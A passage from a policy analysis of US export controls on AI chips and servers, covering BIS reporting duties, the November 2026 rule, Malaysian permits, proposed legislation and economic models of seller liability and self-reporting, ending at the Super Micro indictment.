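These certifications still matter for liability. A false statement to BIS is a violation in itself, so if the recipient never had the screening system that the seller described, BIS may be able to penalise the seller without tracing any chips. The EAR also treat statements to BIS as continuing, so a company must notify BIS if it learns that an important fact it stated has changed. This duty could require a licensed seller to report some diversions, though it is less clear how long the duty lasts after delivery.

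### The November 2026 rule: reporting in place of a licence

The November rule requires a licence for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the seller reports the sale. BIS can add countries to this list, and the rule also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries.

Whoever makes the transaction must report it, which according to Morrison Foerster means the exporter, the reexporter or the party making an in-country transfer. If an American server maker sells to a Singapore distributor, which resells the servers to an American cloud company for a data centre nearby, both sales would therefore seem to need a report. BIS publishes the filing instructions on its website under "Exclusion Note Submission" and warns there that they may change. A seller that relies on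 the exemption has to check them before each sale, because a seller that fails to meet the conditions has exported without a licence it needed.

The case for the exemption is fairly strong. American cloud companies run large data centres in these countries, and reviewing a licence application for every delivery would take up officials' time on sales with little risk of smuggling. BIS can also demand records from an American parent, fine it, and if necessary locate its managers.

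The reports will be most useful if BIS can check them against other evidence. If a report gave serial numbers and the data centre's address, as the older reports on high-performance computers did, an inspector could visit the building and check the machines. A report that gave only a buyer's name and the number of servers would mostly show BIS how large the exempt trade is. Both kinds of report depend on the seller's account of who the buyer is.

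#### American companies with Chinese owners

According to BIS's summary, the exemption is available to companies with an American headquarters *or* an American ultimate parent. On that wording, a Chinese company's subsidiary with its head office in California would seem to qualify. In November 2026, CBS News reported on Chinese-owned firms based in the United States.

A Chinese company's American subsidiary would still need a licence in most cases, because the exemption applies only to the new five-country requirement and the older headquarters requirement remains in force. For example, Aivres, Inspur's reported subsidiary in California, would need a licence to ship AI servers to its own data centre in Malaysia, despite its American address.

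However, Aivres reportedly acted as a seller, and the November rule deals more directly with the route through an Indonesian telecoms provider. An Indonesian company has no American headquarters or parent, so any seller, whether Aivres or Dell, now needs a licence to send it AI servers. But Aivres can still buy from American suppliers inside the United States without an export licence, so the government would have to catch the problem when the servers leave the country.

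The exemption is weaker when the buyer has no Chinese parent company. Suppose two Chinese investors directly own a company in Texas, which orders 50 servers for a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The company is headquartered in the US and has no corporate parent in China, so according to BIS's summary it could receive the servers without a licence once the seller reported the sale. A buyer that intended to divert the servers could set itself up in the same way, though ownership by Chinese citizens is not evidence of smuggling, and these investors may have no connection with any Chinese AI developer. BIS could learn very little about such risks from a company's registered address, so the report would need to include who owns the buyer and who will use the servers.

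An even simpler deception is to register a shell company in Delaware, which anyone can do, and call it the headquarters. The seller should notice if the headquarters has no staff, and BIS's red flags about customers with little business background would apply. If the seller is fooled, it may unknowingly report the false headquarters to BIS.

### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

The November rule also controls remote use worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it has knowledge that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS decides on applications case by case.

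Until then, renting out computing power was largely outside the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the rules did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud. BIS confirmed this in 2014. Tencent could therefore plan to lease Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia.

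BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

At eight chips per server, this is about 95 servers, worth less than $30 million at the earlier assumed price of $300,000 each. The H200 has the same computing speed, so it reaches the threshold at the same number of chips. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so only about 333 chips reach the threshold.

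For comparison, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which are about as fast as H100s at this kind of arithmetic. The threshold is a little over a third of that cluster. A Chinese university group or small company could rent computing power well below the threshold, whereas a company training a leading model would far exceed it.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents 500 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two sites is below the threshold if the sites are separate, but above it if they are linked, because the chips then total 1,000. Operators therefore have a reason to keep sites separate, at least on paper, and officials may find it hard to tell from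 outside whether two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of counting chips across sites to be key issues in the comments on the rule, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The control can also apply after the first sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence. The original seller may no longer be involved. This puts the duty on the company that can see the change, since the operator knows whose accounts use the machines.

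Data centres that already provided this much computing power before the rule appeared must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, or "face future export restrictions". Even an operator that applies promptly could miss the deadline if BIS decides too late. Morrison Foerster think BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a good argument that it lacked fair notice about its past services, but a poor one about services it continues after the deadline.

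The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social media site, because BIS says they do not pose the same threat. But chips that rank videos can also train a language model later the same day. The seller cannot tell which use the chips are put to, and the operator may not be able to either unless it monitors its customers' work closely.

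The rule makes it harder for sellers to stay ignorant about their customers. BIS says that exporters, data centres and chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. This is more than BIS's general guidance calls for when there are no red flags. But the licence requirement still depends on the seller's knowledge. A seller that asks sensible questions and receives a convincing false answer is probably safe, and BIS may never learn about the Chinese customer.

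The rule may be harder to interpret because the Treasury and the National Security Council helped write it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Companies will still take their questions about linked data centres and recommender systems to BIS.

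### Malaysia's notice requirement

US rules give BIS little information when a server leaves Malaysia for another country. Since July 2025, Malaysia has itself required anyone who plans to export AI chips of US origin, or ship them through the country, to get a permit and give Malaysian authorities at least 30 days' notice.

Under the Malaysian trade ministry MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, a company first checks its product against a technical specification. If the product meets the specification, or the company cannot tell whether it does, the company fills in an assessment form. If the product does not meet the specification, the normal export procedure applies.

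The notice covers shipments leaving Malaysia, the most important point for catching smuggling through the country, and gives officials time to stop them. Like the US declaration, it depends on exporters describing their goods honestly, and a smuggler who labels AI servers as ordinary computers will not file it. The notice also does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses them over the internet. Because it goes to the Malaysian government, BIS benefits only if Malaysia shares the information.

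The November rule gives Malaysia more reason to cooperate. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system.

The table sums up the duties now in force.

| Duty | Who reports | What they report | When | What the report cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export declaration | Exporter or freight forwarder | Goods, quantity, value, destination and recipient | Before the goods leave the United States | Later resale; shipments between foreign countries |
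| Record-keeping | Any company in a transaction under the EAR | Contracts, invoices and other records | On request; records kept for five years | Anything BIS does not think to ask for |
| Chip factories' reports | Factories making AI chips for authorized designers | Designer, vetting form, products and quantities | Quarterly, within 30 days | The designer's customers; most orders from approved designers |
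| Approved data centres | Data centre operator | Hardware inventory | Twice a year | Removals between reports; false entries |
| H200-class sales to China | Licence applicant, with a US laboratory | Sales volumes, customer screening, remote users and test results | With the application; tests before export | New or disguised users after delivery |
| Exempt sales to five countries | Exporter, reexporter or transferor | Sales to companies with a US headquarters or parent | As BIS's online instructions require | Hidden ownership, if the seller was deceived |
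| Malaysian notice | Anyone exporting or transiting US AI chips | Planned shipment and assessment of the chip | At least 30 days ahead | Mislabelled goods; remote use inside Malaysia |

### Proposals in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, would create a more direct duty to report. It is best known for requiring AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. The Senate text as introduced would also require a company that exports AI chips under a licence or other authorisation to tell BIS promptly if it obtains credible information that a chip is somewhere other than the approved location, has gone to a different user, or has been tampered with.

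A seller that discovers a diversion does not always have to tell BIS now. The duty to correct earlier statements may cover a licensed sale, as described above, but a company can dispute what it originally stated and whether the change was important. The bill would leave less room for such disputes. For example, if a server maker received a support call from China about a server licensed for Singapore, it would have to report the call.

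The bill's duty is tied to licensed exports, so it would probably not have required Nvidia to report what it knew about Megaspeed in June 2025, when most sales to Southeast Asia needed no licence. The November rule has narrowed this gap by requiring licences for five more countries. Sales to American-owned buyers there could still fall outside the duty, unless BIS treated their exemption from licensing as an authorisation or asked companies to report later discoveries in its reporting instructions.

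The phrase "credible information" also leaves companies unsure when to report. An anonymous email may be a competitor's invention, and a server offered for sale online may be a fake. If companies report everything, BIS will spend much of its time on bad leads, but if they wait for proof, the servers will be gone. BIS could help by publishing examples of credible information, such as a support call from China that matches a real serial number.

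Another proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, was introduced in 2025 by Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner. It would set up a BIS programme under which whistleblowers could receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that resulted from their information. On a fine of $60 million, the maximum in the earlier example of 100 servers, the reward would be between $6 million and $18 million. The bill would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

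Rewards for insiders would bring in information that company reports are unlikely to contain. A reseller that invented an end user will not report itself, but its bookkeeper or warehouse manager may know what happened. The programme would work less well against a small foreign reseller that never paid its fine, because the reward comes out of the money collected. It would be more promising against a large company with assets in the United States that had ignored its own staff.

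Both bills have little time left to become law in the present Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its supporters must introduce it again. Before the deadline, supporters can also attach the contents of either bill to another bill, which is a common way for export control measures to pass.

### What companies object to

Companies object to the cost of these duties, and how valid the objection is depends on what BIS asks for. A server maker generally knows its products' serial numbers and its direct customer's name, so it can report these cheaply. Tracing a foreign buyer's owners through several countries, or repeatedly asking a distributor who has the servers now, costs much more. Small resellers bear the highest cost per server because they need much the same forms and legal advice for ten servers as a large company needs for ten thousand.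 BIS could reduce the burden by collecting serial numbers electronically from the manufacturer and asking each later seller only for the name and address of the next holder.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) was submitted in the consultation on the rule that created the chip factories' quarterly report. That report was still in the regulations in March 2026. Companies can argue for changes again in the consultation on the November rule.

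Confidentiality is a more serious worry for some customers. A report on 5,000 servers for one site in Johor would show how fast a cloud company was expanding, and a chip factory's report can show how well a designer's new product is selling. The usual reply is that the 2018 Act restricts the release of licensing information and other data that companies give BIS, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Companies commenting on the November rule can also file a confidential version alongside a public one.

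This protects companies reasonably well against competitors who ask the government for the files, but not against a leak or a hack. It also doesn't satisfy foreign customers who object to the US government having the information at all. BIS could reduce both problems by collecting less. It needs to know which servers are in a building and who controls them, but it rarely needs to know what the customer paid.

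Sellers also warn that they will lose business because of the paperwork, since foreign customers may prefer a supplier that asks fewer questions. The risk is greatest for products that buyers can easily replace. Nvidia's best chips have been scarce enough for server makers to hoard them, so a seller that loses one customer can often find another. The objection will be stronger if supply catches up with demand or Chinese chips improve.

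This objection also applies more strongly to licences than to reports. A Singaporean cloud company now has to wait while its supplier applies for a licence, which BIS may refuse. An American competitor in Singapore can receive the same servers once the supplier meets the reporting conditions. The Singaporean company has good reason to feel badly treated, and it would probably accept the same reporting conditions to get the servers on the same terms.

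## What economic theory predicts about liability and reporting

Export controls on AI servers work only if companies expect to lose more than they gain by breaking the rules. Economists have studied this comparison since the 1960s, mostly for ordinary crime, accidents and money laundering. Their models imply that a modest chance of detection can deter a large server maker, but that fines of any size may fail to deter a small reseller. This supports making large sellers liable for more of what happens after a sale. But liability can also discourage companies from investigating themselves, and heavy fines for failing to report can lead them to file more reports than officials can use.

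### The chance of detection

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as a decision about costs and benefits. A company breaks the law if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay, so a penalty deters when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose a server maker can sell $100 million of AI servers to a buyer that it knows will send them to China. The sale would earn a profit of $10 million, and the penalty is twice the value of the sale, the usual statutory maximum for a civil fine. The company breaks even when the chance of detection is

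$10 million ÷ $200 million = 5 per cent

The sale loses money on average if the chance of detection is above 5 per cent. That threshold is harder for the government to reach than it looks, because "detection" has to cover everything up to the payment of the fine. Suppose investigators find the servers 20 per cent of the time, trace half of those they find back to the seller, and win half of the resulting cases. The chance of a fine is then only 5 per cent, and the company does not lose money on average by going ahead.

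The break-even point also rises quickly if the profit is larger or the penalty is smaller. If the Chinese buyer pays a premium that lifts the profit to $40 million, the government needs a 20 per cent chance of detection. It needs the same 20 per cent if the profit stays at $10 million but BIS usually settles for a quarter of the maximum penalty. With both changes, it needs 80 per cent.

Becker concluded that governments could often save money by detecting fewer offences and fining offenders more heavily, because investigators are expensive and a fine only transfers money. That approach suits a small agency like BIS. But Becker also discussed the common view among judges that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity, which would be true of offenders who like taking risks.

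The model assumes that whoever makes the decision knows roughly how likely the penalty is and will be the one to pay it. That is reasonable for the board of a large server maker, but less so for its sales staff. A salesperson who earns a $300,000 commission on the sale will not pay the $200 million fine, and the worst the employer can usually do is dismiss them. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of this research, treat the difference between a firm's incentives and its employees' as a separate problem. This difference is one reason for governments to threaten individuals with prison as well as fining their employer.

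### Sellers that cannot pay

Suppose a reseller with $2 million in assets makes the same $100 million sale. The buyer pays in advance, and the owners move the $10 million profit abroad before anyone investigates. BIS can impose a $200 million fine, but it can collect only $2 million. Even if the reseller is certain to be caught, its owners gain $8 million overall, and a larger fine would not change that.

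Lawyers call a company "judgment proof" if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) uses a model of accidents in which a company can spend effort on care to make harm less likely. If the harm could exceed the company's assets, the company has no reason to worry about the part it could never pay for. A reseller with $2 million, for example, has no reason to worry about the other $98 million of harm from a $100 million diversion. Under strict liability, such a company therefore takes too little care and takes on too much risky business.

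This describes small resellers well, with two qualifications. If investigators can freeze the profit before it leaves, the reseller stands to lose both the profit and its assets, and a chance of detection above 83 per cent would deter it, though few investigators could achieve that. The reseller also stands to lose future business if BIS cuts it off from American goods, but this matters much less to owners who can quickly register a new company than to an established firm with years of honest profits ahead. The threat of prison would deter such owners more, if the United States could get them extradited.

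Another answer is to keep out sellers that could not pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied rules that require companies to hold a certain amount of assets or insurance before they may do something dangerous. Nobody seems to have proposed this for resellers of AI chips. They could post a bond, for example, which they would forfeit if their servers reached China. To deter the sale above, the bond and the reseller's other assets would need to be worth at least

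$10 million ÷ chance of detection

With a 20 per cent chance of detection, that is $50 million. Few small resellers could raise that much, and Shavell acknowledges that such requirements can exclude companies that would have done no harm. Insurance would be cheaper for them, but it improves a company's behaviour only if the insurer can observe how careful it is. An insurer in London may know no more than BIS does about what happens in a warehouse in Johor.

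### Large sellers as gatekeepers

If fines cannot deter the reseller, the government can still try to stop it from getting the servers. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people for failing to prevent someone else's misconduct. A gatekeeper in this sense is anyone who can block an offence by refusing to cooperate. Accountants, for instance, can be held liable for a client's fraud because the client often needs their signature to commit it.

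Kraakman argued that holding gatekeepers liable for others' misconduct makes sense when practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoer and gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to step in. It also requires that a wrongdoer refused by one gatekeeper cannot turn to another, and that gatekeepers can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Ordinary penalties fail to deter wrongdoers like the small reseller. Server makers also have little commercial reason to stop a diversion, since they earn the same profit wherever the servers end up. They care about their reputation and their relations with the US government, but if the prosecutors are right, these concerns did not stop the sales at issue in the Super Micro case.

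If Dell turns down a reseller, the reseller can try Gigabyte or HPE. Nvidia is harder to replace because all of these companies need its chips, but the reports about Megaspeed suggest that Nvidia's refusal does not stop its customers from selling to the same buyer. Making every server maker liable would help because each would then have its own reason to refuse.

Detection used to be the weak point because a seller several steps from the customer could see so little, but it is becoming cheaper. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the aim is to help combat smuggling and diversion. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*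 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that neoclouds will have to use the software to prove where their chips are. A smuggler can still keep a server offline or buy through a company that is not a neocloud. But Nvidia evidently has the bargaining power to impose conditions on customers who have already bought its chips.

### Strict liability against negligence

A negligence rule makes a seller pay for a diversion only if it took less care than the law required, while strict liability makes it pay for any diversion. The current rule for a company that lawfully sells to an independent buyer is more lenient than either, because it usually excuses carelessness.

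In the simplest model, a solvent seller takes the same care under negligence as under strict liability. The model assumes that a court knows exactly which checks are worth their cost. Under negligence, the seller carries out those checks to avoid paying damages. Under strict liability, it carries out the same checks because they are the ones that cost less than the damages they prevent.

Strict liability works better than negligence when the court knows less than the seller. To apply a negligence rule, BIS or a judge must decide whether the seller should have visited the data centre, looked up its electricity supply or called its bank. Smugglers change their methods, so last year's list of sensible checks may be out of date. Under strict liability, officials only need to establish where the servers went, and the seller has to work out how to prevent diversion.

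Strict liability also affects how much a company sells, one of the main differences from negligence covered in *Economic Analysis of Law* (Shavell, 2000). Suppose a server maker does every required check on its resellers and one order in 20 still goes to China. Under negligence, it owes nothing for those orders and can ignore them when deciding how many servers to sell through resellers. Under strict liability, it is liable for them, so it has a reason to sell fewer servers through resellers and more directly to data centres it knows.

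The advantage can reverse for a poor seller. Take the reseller with $2 million in assets, and suppose for simplicity that BIS detects every diversion. Without checks, an order has a 10 per cent chance of going to China. Checks costing $180,000 would cut that chance to 2 per cent.

| Rule | Expected cost without checks | Expected cost with checks | What the reseller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10% × $2 million = $200,000 | $180,000 + 2% × $2 million = $220,000 | Skips the checks |
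| Negligence | 10% × $2 million = $200,000 | $180,000 | Does the checks |

Negligence works better here because the reseller owes nothing once it has done the checks. Under strict liability, it would pay for the checks and still risk its $2 million. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that Shavell's 1986 analysis treated care as effort rather than money. This matters because a reseller close to bankruptcy that spends money on checks leaves less for BIS to collect.

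On this reasoning, strict liability suits large sellers and negligence suits small ones. American law comes close to the reverse, since the small reseller that makes the unlawful export is strictly liable, despite being the least able to pay, and the large first seller usually is not. But no standard of care would change the behaviour of a reseller that set out to smuggle.

### Making the first seller answer for the destination

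These models suggest that the company that first sells a finished AI server should pay a civil penalty if the server later reaches a forbidden country or user, regardless of what the company knew. If Super Micro sold a server to a distributor in Singapore and investigators found it in Shenzhen, Super Micro would owe the penalty. Criminal charges would still require wilfulness.

Nobody appears to have proposed this publicly. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, Alperovitch (2026), who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee that the government should use civil penalties more because they require less evidence than prosecutions. He wanted companies that broke the rules to face fines, lose their export privileges and have their names published. These measures would raise both the chance and the size of a penalty in Becker's formula but would not penalize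 the innocent first seller.

Congress has concentrated on other measures. In June, Feith (2026) recommended six bills in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, and none of them, as described there, would make sellers liable for resale. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. The Act's location tracking or inventory monitoring would make first-seller liability more practical by giving sellers a better chance of finding out where their products are.

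Lawmakers would have to decide whether "first seller" means Nvidia or the server maker. In principle the choice matters less than it seems, because two parties who can both pay and can bargain freely will shift a penalty between them by contract, a standard result covered in Polinsky and Shavell's survey. If Nvidia were liable, it could make Super Micro promise to cover the penalty, and Super Micro could ask the same of its distributors. This would stop working at the small reseller, which could pay only $2 million. A company further up the supply chain would then have to demand a deposit, require tracking software or itself deliver the servers to the data centre.

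In practice, the server maker seems the better choice. It knows which chips are in which server and is one step closer to the buyer, and there are still few enough large server makers for BIS to watch. Lawmakers would also have to set a time limit, because a maker can reasonably be held responsible for a server in its first few years, but not reasonably for one that a data centre sells as scrap a decade later.

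#### Can sellers control resale?

Sellers would object that they cannot control what independent companies do with their products. EMSNow's *The Critical Effort to Combat Illicit Chip Diversion*, which gives the chip industry's view of diversion to Russia, says smugglers evade "even the most sophisticated screening and due diligence efforts". The Institute for Science and International Security's *Action from Semiconductor Companies is Long Overdue* responds to a similar argument by pointing to the scale of exports to Russia, which it says calls for "action rather than excuses". A Senate subcommittee accused some chip companies of trying to "wash their hands of any real responsibility" for their distributors, according to Kharon's *Senate Calls Out Semiconductor Industry for Weak Export Control Compliance*.

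The industry is right that no seller can stop every diversion, but the argument for strict liability does not depend on that. It is enough that the seller can reduce the odds. Suppose one $100 million order in 20 goes to China, and the government detects and traces half of these. The first seller's expected penalty on each order is

5% × 50% × $200 million = $5 million

If better checks cut diversion to one order in 100, the expected penalty falls to $1 million. The seller would gain by spending up to $4 million per order on those checks. Under the present rule, a seller that sees no red flags expects to pay nothing, so the same checks save it nothing in fines.

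Sellers could spend money on many kinds of checks. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) lists several that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants BIS to develop with chip companies. Sellers could forbid customers to resell chips, verify customers' addresses and regularly audit distributors' sales data. A contractual ban on resale will not deter a smuggler, but an audit might, and so might a seller's refusal to repair or update servers that had been moved.

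#### Would sellers abandon honest customers?

The more serious objection is that sellers would stop serving whole groups of customers. In the example above, the expected penalty of $5 million is below the $10 million profit, so the seller makes the sale. Suppose instead that among new resellers in some country, one order in five goes to China and the seller cannot tell which. The expected penalty is then 20% × 50% × $200 million = $20 million. The seller would refuse all of these resellers' orders, including the four in five that would not go to China. It stops selling to a group once it expects more than one order in 10 to go to China.

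Losing some honest customers may be a price worth paying if diversion does enough harm. The trouble is that a fine of twice the sale has no particular connection to the harm. In standard theory, a strict liability fine should equal

harm ÷ chance of detection

If diverting these servers did $20 million of harm and BIS detected half of all diversions, the right fine would be $40 million. The seller would then keep serving a group until half of its orders were going to China. If the harm were $100 million, the right fine would be $200 million. Nobody can reliably estimate the dollar value of the help that a few hundred AI servers give to China's armed forces, so officials would have to choose the figure largely by judgment.

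Honest customers could also win sellers back by running tracking software, letting an inspector in or taking delivery directly from the manufacturer. A large Malaysian data centre could do this easily, but a university or start-up that wanted two servers might find no seller willing to go to the trouble, and would have to rent from a cloud company. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the related worry that controls could undermine the industry that gives the United States its lead. As with reporting duties, that risk is small while buyers have no good substitute for Nvidia's best chips.

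A first-seller rule with a moderate fine therefore seems defensible, especially for sales through resellers. A fine at the current statutory maximum would be hard to justify, since Congress set that maximum with violators in mind, not sellers who had taken every reasonable precaution.

### When a company's own checks count against it

Strict liability can also make a company less willing to look for violations. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, considered a firm that is liable for its employees' crimes whether or not it tried to prevent them. Monitoring deters crimes, which reduces the firm's fines, but it also produces emails, audit reports and witnesses that help the government prove the crimes that still occur. If the second effect is larger, the firm saves money by monitoring less.

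Suppose employees of a server maker make 10 unlawful sales a year when nobody checks on them, and the government detects one in 10. A compliance programme would leave records that raised detection to one in two. The fine is $50 million per sale.

| | No programme | Programme that stops 4 of 10 sales | Programme that stops 9 of 10 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful sales | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Share the government detects | 10% | 50% | 50% |
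| Expected fines | $50 million | $150 million | $25 million |

The programme in the middle column prevents four unlawful sales and exposes three more, but it triples the company's fines, so a company that cared only about money would not set it up. Only the much more effective programme in the last column saves the company more than it costs. Whether strict liability has a perverse effect therefore depends on how well monitoring works and how much of what it finds reaches the government.

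The second of these is likely to be high in the AI server trade. Support calls, serial numbers and location data all leave a written record, and BIS built its case against Cadence partly on what different employees had noticed. A seller that installs tracking software may learn that 50 of its servers are in Shenzhen. If the first seller is liable and gets no discount for disclosure, that information could cost it millions.

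The present knowledge rule has a similar problem, because learning more can make a company liable when it otherwise would not be. BIS's warnings against self-blinding are meant to prevent this, but it is hard to prove that a company chose not to install software it had no duty to install. First-seller liability would remove the legal reward for ignorance but not the practical one that Arlen describes. Nvidia may have decided to require tracking anyway partly for political reasons, since the decision came days before senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling.

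Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compared strict liability with rules that reduce a company's penalty if it monitors its staff or reports wrongdoing. The basic idea is to keep a high penalty for companies that do neither and offer large reductions to those that do. In the example, the programme in the middle column exposes the company to three fines instead of one. If it costs $5 million to run, the company gains from having it only if the fine falls below

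($50 million − $5 million) ÷ 3 = $15 million

The discount would have to be more than 70 per cent. Rewarding monitoring and reporting separately also helps. If a company with poor monitoring could get no discount, it would have no reason to report a violation it found by chance.

Discounts for compliance programmes require officials to judge whether a programme is real. As with negligence, BIS may not know which checks work. A company can buy an impressive manual and train its staff every year without changing how its sales managers behave. A discount for reporting is safer in this respect, because BIS can confirm whether a report was true.

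### Discounts for companies that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, address how large the discount for reporting should be. In their model, offenders know what they have done and choose between a certain, smaller penalty for confessing and the chance of a larger one for staying silent. The government can set the smaller penalty at, or just below, the expected value of the larger one.

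For the server maker in the first example, with a 5 per cent chance of detection and a $200 million fine, the expected fine is $10 million. The company will report itself if the penalty for self-reporting is slightly less than $10 million, a discount of just over 95 per cent from the full fine. Deterrence is practically unchanged because, before the sale, the company still expects to lose its $10 million profit whether it plans to confess or keep quiet.

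If BIS offered a more ordinary discount and halved the fine to $100 million, only companies that put their chance of being caught above 50 per cent would have a financial reason to report. The violations that are hardest to detect therefore need the largest discounts, but officials would find it difficult to defend to Congress a 95 per cent reduction for a company that shipped AI servers to China.

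Kaplow and Shavell find two advantages in self-reporting. First, the government saves money because it does not have to detect those who confess. If it has 100 suspect sales and wants a 5 per cent chance of investigating each, it must investigate five. If the sellers in 60 of them confess, it needs to investigate only two of the other 40 to keep the same odds. Second, self-reporting replaces a small risk of a ruinous fine with a certain but moderate fine, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. For AI servers, an early report may also help officials stop the next shipment.

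The model fits a solvent company whose new managers discover an old violation, but it fits less well when the person who would have to sign the report arranged the sale and could go to prison for it. A company that confesses also risks angering shareholders and losing its export privileges, so the fine may be the smaller part of its losses. For the reseller with $2 million in assets, a 5 per cent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of only $100,000. BIS could induce it to confess with a fine below that, but a fine that small would not deter anyone.

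### When fines produce too many reports

A duty to report suspicious customers can also fail if the fine for not reporting is too high. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, working paper 2006, journal article 2011) models banks that watch for money laundering. The bank sees how suspicious each transaction is and decides whether to report it. The government uses these reports to choose what to investigate, and fines the bank if an unreported transaction later turns out to be criminal. A higher fine makes the bank report weaker suspicions as well. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports nearly everything, and the government can no longer tell which transactions the bank found most suspicious.

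The same could happen with AI servers. Suppose sellers handle 1,000 orders a year. Ten look very suspicious, and each has a 50 per cent chance of going to China. Another 90 look slightly odd, and each has a 5 per cent chance. The remaining 900 look normal, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance. Each report costs the seller $2,000, and a diversion comes to light by itself 10 per cent of the time. BIS has the staff to investigate 10 orders.

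A seller reports an order when the expected fine for not reporting it is more than $2,000. With a fine of $100,000, the expected fine is $5,000 for a very suspicious order (50% × 10% × $100,000) but only $500 for a slightly odd one. The seller therefore reports only the 10 most suspicious orders.

| Fine for failing to report a diversion | Orders reported | Diversions BIS can expect to find |
|---|---|---|
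| None | 0 | 0.1 |
| $100,000 | 10 | 5 |
| $1 million | 100 | 1 |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 0.1 |

With the highest fine, BIS does no better than if it had no reports and picked 10 orders at random. Takáts's general point is that "more reports can mean less information". The remedies include lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of $8,000 would raise the cost of a report to $10,000. Sellers would then report only the 10 most suspicious orders, even with a $1 million fine.

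The result holds only if the government cannot tell a serious report from a defensive one. In the example, BIS would lose nothing if sellers honestly marked their 10 worst orders, or if its staff could sort the reports with little effort. Real reports usually contain some detail, so the effect is unlikely to be this extreme. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections of Italian banks led to more reports, and that the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. AI servers also change hands far less often than money does, which makes a large volume of reports easier to manage.

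Over-reporting is mainly a danger when a reporting duty depends on suspicion. If every seller had to give BIS the serial number and address of every server, most of the reports would concern honest sales, but they would still be useful because an official who found a server in Shenzhen could look up its serial number and see who had it last. The Chip Security Act's proposed duty to report "credible information" carries a greater risk of over-reporting.

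First-seller liability could make this worse if any report earned the seller a discount. A server maker could then file a vague warning about every order and claim the discount whenever one of its servers turned up in China. BIS could avoid this by giving the discount only for reports that identified particular servers and explained why the seller thought they had moved.

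## Smuggling cases and estimates of how many chips get through

A fine deters a server maker only if the company thinks it might be caught, and nobody can directly observe how often officials catch violators. Criminal cases offer some evidence, and they are the best public record of how servers get past a seller's compliance staff, because investigators can obtain audit reports, private messages and warehouse video. But an indictment contains only prosecutors' allegations. Few defendants in these cases are known to have admitted anything, and the most prominent is awaiting trial.

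### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded Super Micro in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor, whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". Each faced charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

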